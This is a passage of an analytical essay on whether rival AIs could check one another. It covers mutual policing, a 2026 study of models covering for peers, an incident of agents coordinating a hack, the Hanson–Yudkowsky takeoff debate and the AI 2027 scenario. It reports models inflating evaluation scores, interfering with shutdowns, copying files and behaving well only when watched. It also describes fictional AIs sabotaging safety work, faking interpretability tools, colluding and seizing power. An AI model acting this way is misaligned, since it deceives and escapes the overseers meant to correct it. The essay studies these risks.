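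The survey's reply also applies to Brin's hope that AIs would want humans as allies. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them. Horses were still worth employing at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Humans could likewise have something to offer AIs, but not enough to support themselves. AIs that understood people well might also leave them with almost nothing through a series of legal trades.

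Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integration needs strong enforcement, which people and simple AI programs couldn't provide for long, even if takeoff were slow. Lasting enforcement would require advanced AIs that already had acceptable values. Integration also needs what they call a soft takeoff, one slow enough for people to keep dealing with AIs as the AIs become more capable. If a small group of AIs quickly became powerful enough to control the world, no gradual scheme would have time to work.

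According to the survey, J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AIs, in which those designed to be moral would keep the unsafe ones in check. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed a community of roughly equal AIs that monitored one another, so that if one started to "go off the rails" the rest could stop it. They argued that such a community would be better placed than humans to notice a single AI improving explosively and intervene, though they did not claim it would always prevent this.

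Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs. People can't check a superintelligence, but they might be able to check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which could check one slightly more capable than itself, and so on up to the superintelligence. Armstrong admitted that communication along the chain could break down, or that one AI could misjudge the smarter one above it. Even if each link has a 95% chance of judging correctly, a ten-link chain in which any error ruins the result would work only about 60% of the time. The bottom AI also has to be trustworthy, and building a trustworthy one may be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that the chain would require solving the same hard problem several times instead of once.

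The survey's main objection to all these schemes is that policing helps only when most of the AIs are safe. It can deal with a single AI that goes wrong, but it fails if most of them share a flaw and makes things worse if they unite against people. Shared flaws are likely because developers reuse each other's techniques. It may also be unclear whether a group of AIs is a society or one AI spread over many machines. The survey therefore treats mutual policing as a variant of the problem of building safe AIs, and favors solving that problem directly.

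Having AIs police one another can reduce the risk if their flaws are unrelated. Suppose each AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a safe majority can always restrain the rest. A single AI then has a 20% chance of being unsafe. With nine AIs whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that most of them are unsafe is about 2%. But if all nine come from the same design and fail together, that chance is still 20%.

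Speed is a separate difficulty. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a hard takeoff "a relative term", because whether a takeoff is too fast to stop depends on who is watching. Suppose human watchers need six months to react and AI watchers need a day. The AI watchers could then cope with an AI that doubles in capability every day as well as the humans could cope with one that doubles every six months, which is growth about 180 times as fast. But an AI that doubles every hour would grow almost 17-million-fold in the day the AI watchers need to react. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that a more sophisticated AI might still overcome the watchers even if they were a hundred times as intelligent as a human network.

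AI watchers also keep their one-day reaction time only if they can act without human approval. Requiring approval for each intervention makes the delay depend on how quickly a person responds, but without that requirement, the watchers can use their powers against people just as quickly.

### Do AIs report or cover for one another?

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested giving several different AIs the same problem and comparing their answers, a modest check that needs no AI police force. A disagreement may reveal that one of the AIs is lying, but the check works only if they don't coordinate their lies. Nobody could test whether AIs would do this when the proposal was written, but researchers can now observe a related tendency.

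*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), which replicates an experiment by Potter and colleagues, gave language models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done honestly. In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the other AI's answers against a pass mark, and the researchers had made sure that the answers deserved to fail. In other scenarios, it had some control over the shutdown setting or the files that contained the other AI. The model also learned about its past dealings with that AI, which carried a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten. The researchers counted how often it inflated the score, interfered with the shutdown, moved the files or behaved honestly only when it believed someone was watching.

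They tested five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They report 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, though an appendix says 100. The models tended to favour the other AI even when the two had got on badly, and favoured it more when they had got on well. The direction of the effect matched the original experiment in most scenarios, but its size often didn't. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The researchers suspect, among other explanations, an unannounced change to Gemini. If so, its honesty as an inspector could also change without notice.

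Solidarity among AIs is probably not the cause. When the researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of AIs uniting against people, but models that are lenient toward everyone they evaluate would not be very useful as inspectors.

The other results don't point to a simple remedy. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally covered for their peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. More reasoning increased misbehaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at three stages of training. Its total rate of misbehaviour across the four kinds hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the rate of moving the files fell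 from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. In this model, training seems to have replaced an obvious kind of misbehaviour with one that is harder to catch.

In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A human overseer who read that reasoning could have caught the misbehavior, though this check will work only as long as models keep writing such reasoning down.

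These results aren't a fair test of Brin's proposal, because the models weren't competing and earned nothing for exposing a peer. The models protected uncooperative AIs less, which supports his proposal by suggesting that hostility helps. But they still protected them somewhat, which suggests that hostility alone won't produce honest inspectors and that the proposal would depend heavily on the rewards.

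Reporting may also require permission to break other rules. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper from a conference on autonomous agents, argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the systems they work in should let them. A whistleblower breaks a duty of confidentiality for the public's benefit, so an agent that can't break any rule can't blow the whistle. But an agent with this freedom may also leak secrets because it has misunderstood what it saw, or because a rival has fed it a false story.

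A 2026 case showed how easily separation can fail. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with roughly 1,200 agents that it meant to work independently. Shivam (2026) reports in *Business Standard* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in activity aimed at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. These agents belonged to one company and had no reason to be rivals, so they lacked most of what Brin asks for, but they still didn't stay separate as OpenAI had intended.

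The case also shows that a fast alarm achieves little when the response is slow or mistaken. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

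## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether one AI could outgrow the world

Rival AIs can restrain one another only if none of them gets far ahead. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks, mostly in blog posts, about whether one would get far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second, in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI raising its own capabilities very quickly.

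Yudkowsky called the question "Local vs. Global Takeoff". In a local takeoff, a single project improves so fast that everyone else stops mattering. In a global takeoff, improvements spread as they appear, so the whole economy speeds up and the leader stays only somewhat ahead.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky started from recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes Good, whose argument leaves open whether self-improvement would happen in one place or everywhere at once.

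Yudkowsky thought a single AI project would outgrow the rest of the world because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A project that makes a better AI can use it to do better AI research, whereas making a better lawnmower doesn't make a company better at designing lawnmowers.

Yudkowsky expected a threshold in AI self-improvement because most programs that improve programs soon run out of improvements to make. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he wrote that an AI would have to understand how to do AI theory, as human researchers try to, and not just rewrite its own source code. He expected a discontinuity once an AI had that understanding. Until then, it would make a few improvements and wait for its programmers, but afterward it could work on whatever was holding it back. He thought a gradual climb would need a lot of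 luck, since the gains from each step would have to shrink at just the right rate to keep the AI near human pace.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) also wrote that once the AI passed the threshold, its gains would cascade until it came close to the limits of its current hardware. He thought a small team could build such an AI, because intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture and good architecture comes from a few deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to learn from less data and with less computation than a human does, so the team wouldn't need the resources of a government or a giant company.

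He gave two reasons why the gains would stay with the team. First, researchers share their work when they have similar values and don't expect the winner to take everything. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, could happily share his work with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate. Second, computing power is harder to share than ideas. Any number of people can use the same design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then keep other AIs out. By the time a second project reached the threshold, the first might already control the hardware that the second needed.

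One reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* doubted that there would be a cascade. The reader wrote that an AI that learned to tidy up the loops in its own code could apply the trick everywhere and would then be finished, and that software tools had been making such improvements for decades. Another reader replied that an AI clever enough to discover the trick would go on to discover others, each one helping it find the next, but admitted that the process could take days or years. The speed depends on how soon each improvement saves as much time as it took to find, and on whether later improvements are harder to find. Neither reader had any data on this.

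A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that the code of a working AI would be fairly short and already well optimised, and that the mind would come from a learning process. This has aged better than much of the debate, because large language models are much like this. Their abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no one, including the model, can simply read through those numbers and correct the bad ones. An AI with a promising idea for its successor usually has to run experiments and train a model to find out whether the idea works. This makes it less plausible that a program could rewrite itself overnight on a few computers, but the feedback remains because AI can still do the research.

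### Strategies for one group, for a majority and for everyone

Yudkowsky's low expectations of institutions rested partly on a point about politics that would apply to any danger. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a few defectors can ruin it. An example would be a worldwide promise never to build advanced AI.
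- A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments. Most regulation is of this kind.
- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, money and determination to do a particular job.

He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. Majoritarian ones can succeed, but someone has to build a movement from nothing and sustain it until it defeats its opponents. That takes a great deal of time and some luck, and it is harder than history books suggest, because they mostly leave out the movements that failed. He advised anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to such a strategy not to bother, and added that one life wouldn't be enough. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but far easier than changing the politics of the world.

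He did say that a majoritarian strategy would suit AI if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of well-behaved AIs could protect people from the rest. Plans like Brin's need both conditions. A local takeoff would rule out the first condition long before a political movement could finish its work.

The sorting is useful, but it makes institutions look weaker than they are. A check doesn't always need a majority behind it when it is used. One supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and one judge can grant an injunction, because earlier majorities created the courts. Money also matters more than Yudkowsky expected. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, the host said people estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million, and Buterin said companies now put a billion dollars into training. A project that large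 has investors, landlords and electricity suppliers, and any of them might refuse to support it.

Yudkowsky himself proposed a local strategy, in which a careful team would build the first self-improving AI and make it "Friendly", meaning that its goals would stay good however many times it changed itself. The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than adopt its programmers' personal values. Hanson replied that many people would still see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But the team's good motives don't answer Hanson's objection that nobody outside the team had agreed to the plan.

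Some readers wondered whether such a team would hold together. One asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Others thought secrecy was manageable, pointing to Apple and to hedge funds that have kept their source code private. Someone then suggested that a programmer who cared enough about the project might kill a colleague to stop a mistake. The staff are the only check left on a project hidden from every outside institution, and this exchange gives little reason for confidence in them.

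### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the important improvements to itself, and go on improving the tools until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

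The closest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968, the team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood the next big technology so early or in such detail. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become unusually productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a look at today's software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of people who make and use the tools.

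Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough, because the mouse helped his engineers work but didn't give them better brains. The distinction is fair, so Engelbart's failure can't refute a forecast about AIs that do the research themselves. Hanson wrote that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. If progress depends on thousands of small discoveries, even a brilliant AI has to make them one after another or get them from others.

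Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Its lead tends to be larger when past wins help it win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when it can easily seize and keep a valuable resource. The lead shrinks when information leaks, when firms follow shared standards, and when they buy inputs from one another, so that a winner's suppliers gain too. Competition law and firms' ownership of shares in one another also help to limit the lead. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including how well and how quickly outsiders can monitor competitors and enforce limits on them.

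Hanson thought history supported his view because competition had become less unequal over time. The kind of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other kind, which is about as unequal as competition can get. Farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky thought farming was the wrong comparison and human brains a better one. Each had picked examples that suited his argument, and there were too few cases for either to show that the other's choice was wrong.

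Hanson's forecast that the first advanced AIs would be uploaded human brains has held up badly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading. Paul Christiano took over the argument for gradual change with a 2018 essay that didn't depend on uploads. The points about leaks and small discoveries don't depend on them either.

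### Law for agents with different values

Even if many AIs stay close in power, people still need some protection from all of them together. Hanson's answer was a legal order shared by AIs and humans. He proposed it in 2009, after a workshop where most of the two dozen experts agreed that future robots had to have the right values.

Hanson disagreed with people who wanted above all for robots to share our values. He thought it mattered more that robots obey the law. If you had to move to another country, you would want to know whether you could earn a living there, what things cost and whether people would rob you, but you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson argued that while robots are close to our own level, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. His own students had mostly wanted robots that were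 weak, short-lived and easy to kill. Once robots are far beyond us, he argued, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to, and what matters most is that they respect our property.

The plan depends on robots using the same law among themselves as with us. An AI that helped seize human property would then damage the rules that protect its own property from other AIs. Hanson's later *Chalmers Reply #2* makes the same proposal and singles out retirement and bequest contracts for strong enforcement. These contracts would let an older generation save for itself and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties.

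*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains when this would work. Law protects the weak because a large group has committed in advance to help whoever is under attack. It holds as long as most of that group, weighted by power, keeps the commitment. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have more power than everyone else combined, so it would be a majority by itself. Hanson's law can therefore bind AIs with very different values only if he is right that no single AI will get too far ahead. One reader of the 2009 post remarked that the law would also have to stop anyone from centralising power, which is the job of checks and balances.

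### A simple growth equation

A small amount of mathematics shows what each side has to assume. Call an AI's capability *x*, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = c·x^p

where *c* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes a model of Bostrom's that gives *p* a meaning. In Bostrom's model, the growth rate is the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. Suppose the AI supplies the effort, in proportion to its capability. If the difficulty never changes, *p* is 1. If each improvement makes the next one harder, *p* is below 1, and if it makes the next one easier, *p* is above 1.

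If a leader at *x* and a follower at *y* both obey the same equation, the ratio *x*/*y* changes at a proportional rate of c·(x^(p−1) − y^(p−1)). For *p* below 1, this rate is negative, so the ratio shrinks towards 1. At *p* = 1, the rate is zero and the ratio stays constant. For *p* above 1, the rate is positive and the ratio grows. The table starts the leader at 1 and the follower at 0.9, with *c* = 1.

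| Time | Leader, p = 2 | Follower, p = 2 | Ratio, p = 2 | Ratio, p = 1 | Ratio, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 1.11 | 1.07 |

With *p* = 2, a lead of about a tenth grows to twelvefold, and most of that increase comes at the very end. Under the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1, when the follower's has only reached 9. No real system can reach infinite capability, so some limit must slow the leader's growth before then.

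Buterin made the same point in his 80,000 Hours interview. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. He thought a sudden leap would be even worse, because whoever first found a way to get, for example, a hundred times as much out of computers could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. He doubted that competitors would stay close to each other in such a race.

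But *p* has to be well above 1 before a small lead becomes a large one. With *p* = 1.1, growth still outpaces any exponential, yet the leader is only 1.18 times as capable as the follower after its capability has grown a hundredfold, and only 1.5 times as capable after it has grown a millionfold. For *p* to equal 2 in Bostrom's model, the difficulty of further progress would have to halve every time capability doubled, or effort would have to grow much faster than capability. To make his case, Yudkowsky has to show that *p* would be close to 2, or that the leader would make a sudden leap or start far ahead, not just that AI speeds up AI research.

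A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* called the use of such schematic equations "horrifically bad". That criticism would be fair if anyone used this equation to make a forecast, since nobody knows what *p* is or whether it stays constant. The equation also leaves out any contact between the two projects, which is what most of Hanson's case is about.

Copying is the easiest kind to add. Suppose the follower also closes the gap at a steady rate *k*, so that its growth becomes c·y^p + k·(x − y). With *p* = 2 and *c* = 1, the ratio of the leader's capability (*x*) to the follower's (*y*) shrinks while *y* is below *k* and grows once *y* is above it. Leaks could therefore keep the follower from falling further behind for years and then stop being enough, unless copying sped up too. It might, since followers can use AI to study what the leader has done.

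A follower could catch up immediately by stealing the leader's trained model, but a leader could also pull further ahead by seizing other people's computers, as Yudkowsky feared. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's model to let a project divide its effort between private self-improvement and trade. The result looks like Yudkowsky's scenario if private self-improvement is more productive, but if trade is more productive, the leader's customers and suppliers grow along with it.

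Hardware limits help a follower catch up with the leader. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient, which can double its efficiency only twice before reaching 100%. A leader that reaches such a limit can't improve further until it gets more hardware, which gives the follower time to catch up. Slow physical experiments could delay the leader in much the same way.

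### How far ahead is the leader in 2026?

So far, the leading companies have stayed close together. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google had been further behind for months, and its previous model, released in early September, scored 157.

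Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. At that rate, Google's three-point deficit in October amounted to a lag of about six weeks.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Part of any such lag is just the time since the last release.

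Other tests give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on cybersecurity alone, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers an earlier set of models, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the headline figures understate how far open models lag.

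All these figures fit Hanson's expectation that information leaks, and a recent case shows that it can leak even when a company tries to hold a capability back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. The company gave access only to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's ranking also puts GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, so the leak that stops one company from getting too far ahead also gives attackers a powerful tool.

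It is less clear how the followers keep up. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If distillation were the whole explanation, followers could never pass the leader, and the leader could slow them down by guarding its answers. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. That is some evidence of independent progress, though the defences may not have worked well.

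A steady lag of a few months is also weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks. In the growth equation, the follower reaches each of the leader's levels after the same delay, whatever the value of *p*. In the table's example with *p* = 2, the lag is always 0.11 units of time. If that represents three months, the follower is three months behind both when the leader is 1.1 times as capable and when the leader is 12 times as capable, about a week before the equation breaks down. Someone who tracked only the lag would miss the leader's growing advantage. Whether progress itself is accelerating would be more informative, and recent measurements of AI research suggest that it is.

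The published lags also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for two months while the follower releases its models at once, a follower that seems three months behind is really five months behind. If the follower holds its models back too, the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

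Companies have ordinary reasons for such delays, including safety tests and a shortage of computing power. But a company that expected its new model to speed up its own research would have another reason to keep the model private, and a stronger one the more useful the model was. UberTool planned to do this, selling a few minor patents and keeping its best tools for itself. In an index of released models, it would have looked like an ordinary company until shortly before it took over.

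## The AI 2027 takeover scenario and Vitalik Buterin's reply

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, also centres on a company that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to build better AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group behind it, the AI Futures Project. Before publishing it in April 2025, the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which a small group of people keeps control of it. The endings branch at a single committee vote, so the story can serve as a test of how institutions might cope with a fast takeoff.

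### The warning and the vote

By March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that can program better than the best human, and much faster. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments slows them down, but they still make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. OpenBrain's main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

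Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it cares about doing research and gaining influence, and treats OpenBrain's written rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

An older model, Agent-3, finds the first clue. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, which suggests that they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Tools that detect what a model is thinking about also show Agent-4 often thinking about deception and takeover, though such tools are prone to false alarms. OpenBrain's safety team writes a memo and asks to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause might let China take the lead. In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the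 *New York Times*.

Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments call for a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee. The members are OpenBrain's leaders and several government officials. The story mentions no judges, legislators or independent scientists among them. By Madison's standard this is a poor check, because both groups have strong reasons to carry on. The company's leaders are judging their own product, and the officials fear losing to China.

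The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the case against it is inconclusive. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. Waiting for better evidence would also be risky, because Agent-4 would make about four years' worth of progress in a month if it kept working. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members changing their votes.

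### How each check performs

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also supplies a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. The next year, they arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with a single AI, Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

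If the committee votes to slow down, it locks the memory shared by copies of Agent-4, so they have to communicate in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its expert team about five times as large. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see its plans. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

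| Check | If the committee votes to continue | If the committee votes to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | They find the problem but can't stop the work | They get outside help and show that Agent-4 lied |
| Weaker AI monitors | They flag some lies but can't follow the research | They read the copies' messages and help to find the lies |
| Oversight Committee | It relies on evidence that Agent-5 controls | It ends up controlling the most powerful AI |
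| Congress | It issues subpoenas, but the work goes on | It pays displaced workers but doesn't gain control of the AI |
| China | Its offer of a pause fails, and its own AI later joins the plot | It signs a treaty that the two countries' AIs designed |

Even in the *AI 2027* ending where humanity loses, the institutions react in time. The staff notice the danger, the committee meets within weeks, and officials have already agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. People can still "pull the plug" in December 2027, two months after the committee's vote. They don't, because the committee made the wrong decision on inconclusive evidence and Agent-5 now controls what the committee sees. In a slower takeoff, they might have had years to discover the mistake.

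Rivalry makes things worse in AI 2027 because the main argument against a pause is that DeepCent is close enough to compete with OpenBrain. Hanson or Brin might find that closeness reassuring. Monitoring also gets harder as the AI improves. AI 2027 calculates that if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, the monitor can check only a tenth of Agent-4's work. A monitor that needs even less computing power could check more of the work but would probably understand less of it.

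The better ending still concentrates power. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee, which now includes the President, must approve every change to the AI's rules. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the rest. This is a sensible separation of powers, but it applies only within the committee. When an opposition candidate asks for Congress to control the AI, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power, and it doesn't recommend this ending either.

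### The dates so far

As of December 2026, the leak and the vote are still ten months away, so events can't yet confirm or refute the most important part of the story. AI 2027 always presented its dates as uncertain. It has AI going from roughly the level of a research engineer to far beyond all humans during 2027, but says this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, in anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

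They have also moved their forecasts later. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, but in the story it arrives in March 2027. In July 2025, changes to their forecasting model made its median a year and a half later. In their next scenario, published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene, rather than at the end of 2027.

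Some of the scenario's earlier predictions have been fairly accurate. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, says it correctly predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds a model from the public in January 2027 because of its dangers. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview nine months earlier.

AI 2027 looks less accurate about how far one company would pull ahead. It puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the real leaders were closer together than that in October 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant written by the same team at the start of the year, already reflected this trend by putting two rivals one month behind OpenBrain.

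### Buterin's reply: defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) does not argue over the scenario's dates, though he expects superhuman AI later than 2027. He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly the same. Yet cures for cancer and ageing are expected by 2029 in the same scenario. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

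Buterin starts with the biological weapons. A disease dies out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease as contagious as measles, where each case leads to about 15 others if nobody is immune, would then lead to only 0.8 and die out.

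The estimate depends heavily on early detection. The weapon in *AI 2027* infects people silently and kills them only after a chemical spray triggers it. If tests miss it, the threefold reduction disappears and each case still leads to 2.5 others. Buterin therefore wants equipment that can detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment in real time. Standard PCR tests can't do this because they detect only known genetic sequences.

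Buterin accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. But the defences may not need to defeat the attack completely. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. This fits the AI 2027 scenario, in which Agent-5 puts off an open coup because people might still be able to turn it off. That caution is also a problem for Buterin's argument, because a patient AI could spend years weakening the defences before it attacked.

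Buterin's biological defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the AI must not control them all. The AI must be unable to disable their defences by hacking. It must also be unable to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks software could become secure enough that even a clever attacker finds no way in, contrary to the common view that attackers always will. If good bug-finding tools are widely available, developers can use them to fix a program before releasing it. Some flaws would remain in unimportant programs, or where programmers misunderstood what people wanted, but he thinks neither exception applies to the computers that keep us alive. He also wants hardware that people can verify, which would help with the chip trapdoors that Peterson and colleagues described. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent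 AIs couldn't write secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes, but in the story those AIs work for the attacker.

Buterin wants to help people resist persuasion through a less centralised internet and AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours in this way. An adviser could help even if it were slightly less capable than the persuader, because its user would no longer face the persuader alone. He admits that getting everyone to use one within a few years would be very difficult. But if a handful of politicians, officials and programmers will make the important decisions, protecting them first might be enough.

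Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every threat requires constant surveillance and somebody powerful enough to carry it out, and an AI that captured this system could turn it against the public. Defences such as air filters and secure software are much harder to misuse. He still favours slowing AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and warns against exempting the military. He thinks racing to build one dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, could leave people without the means to resist it if it went wrong.

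### Who would build the defences?

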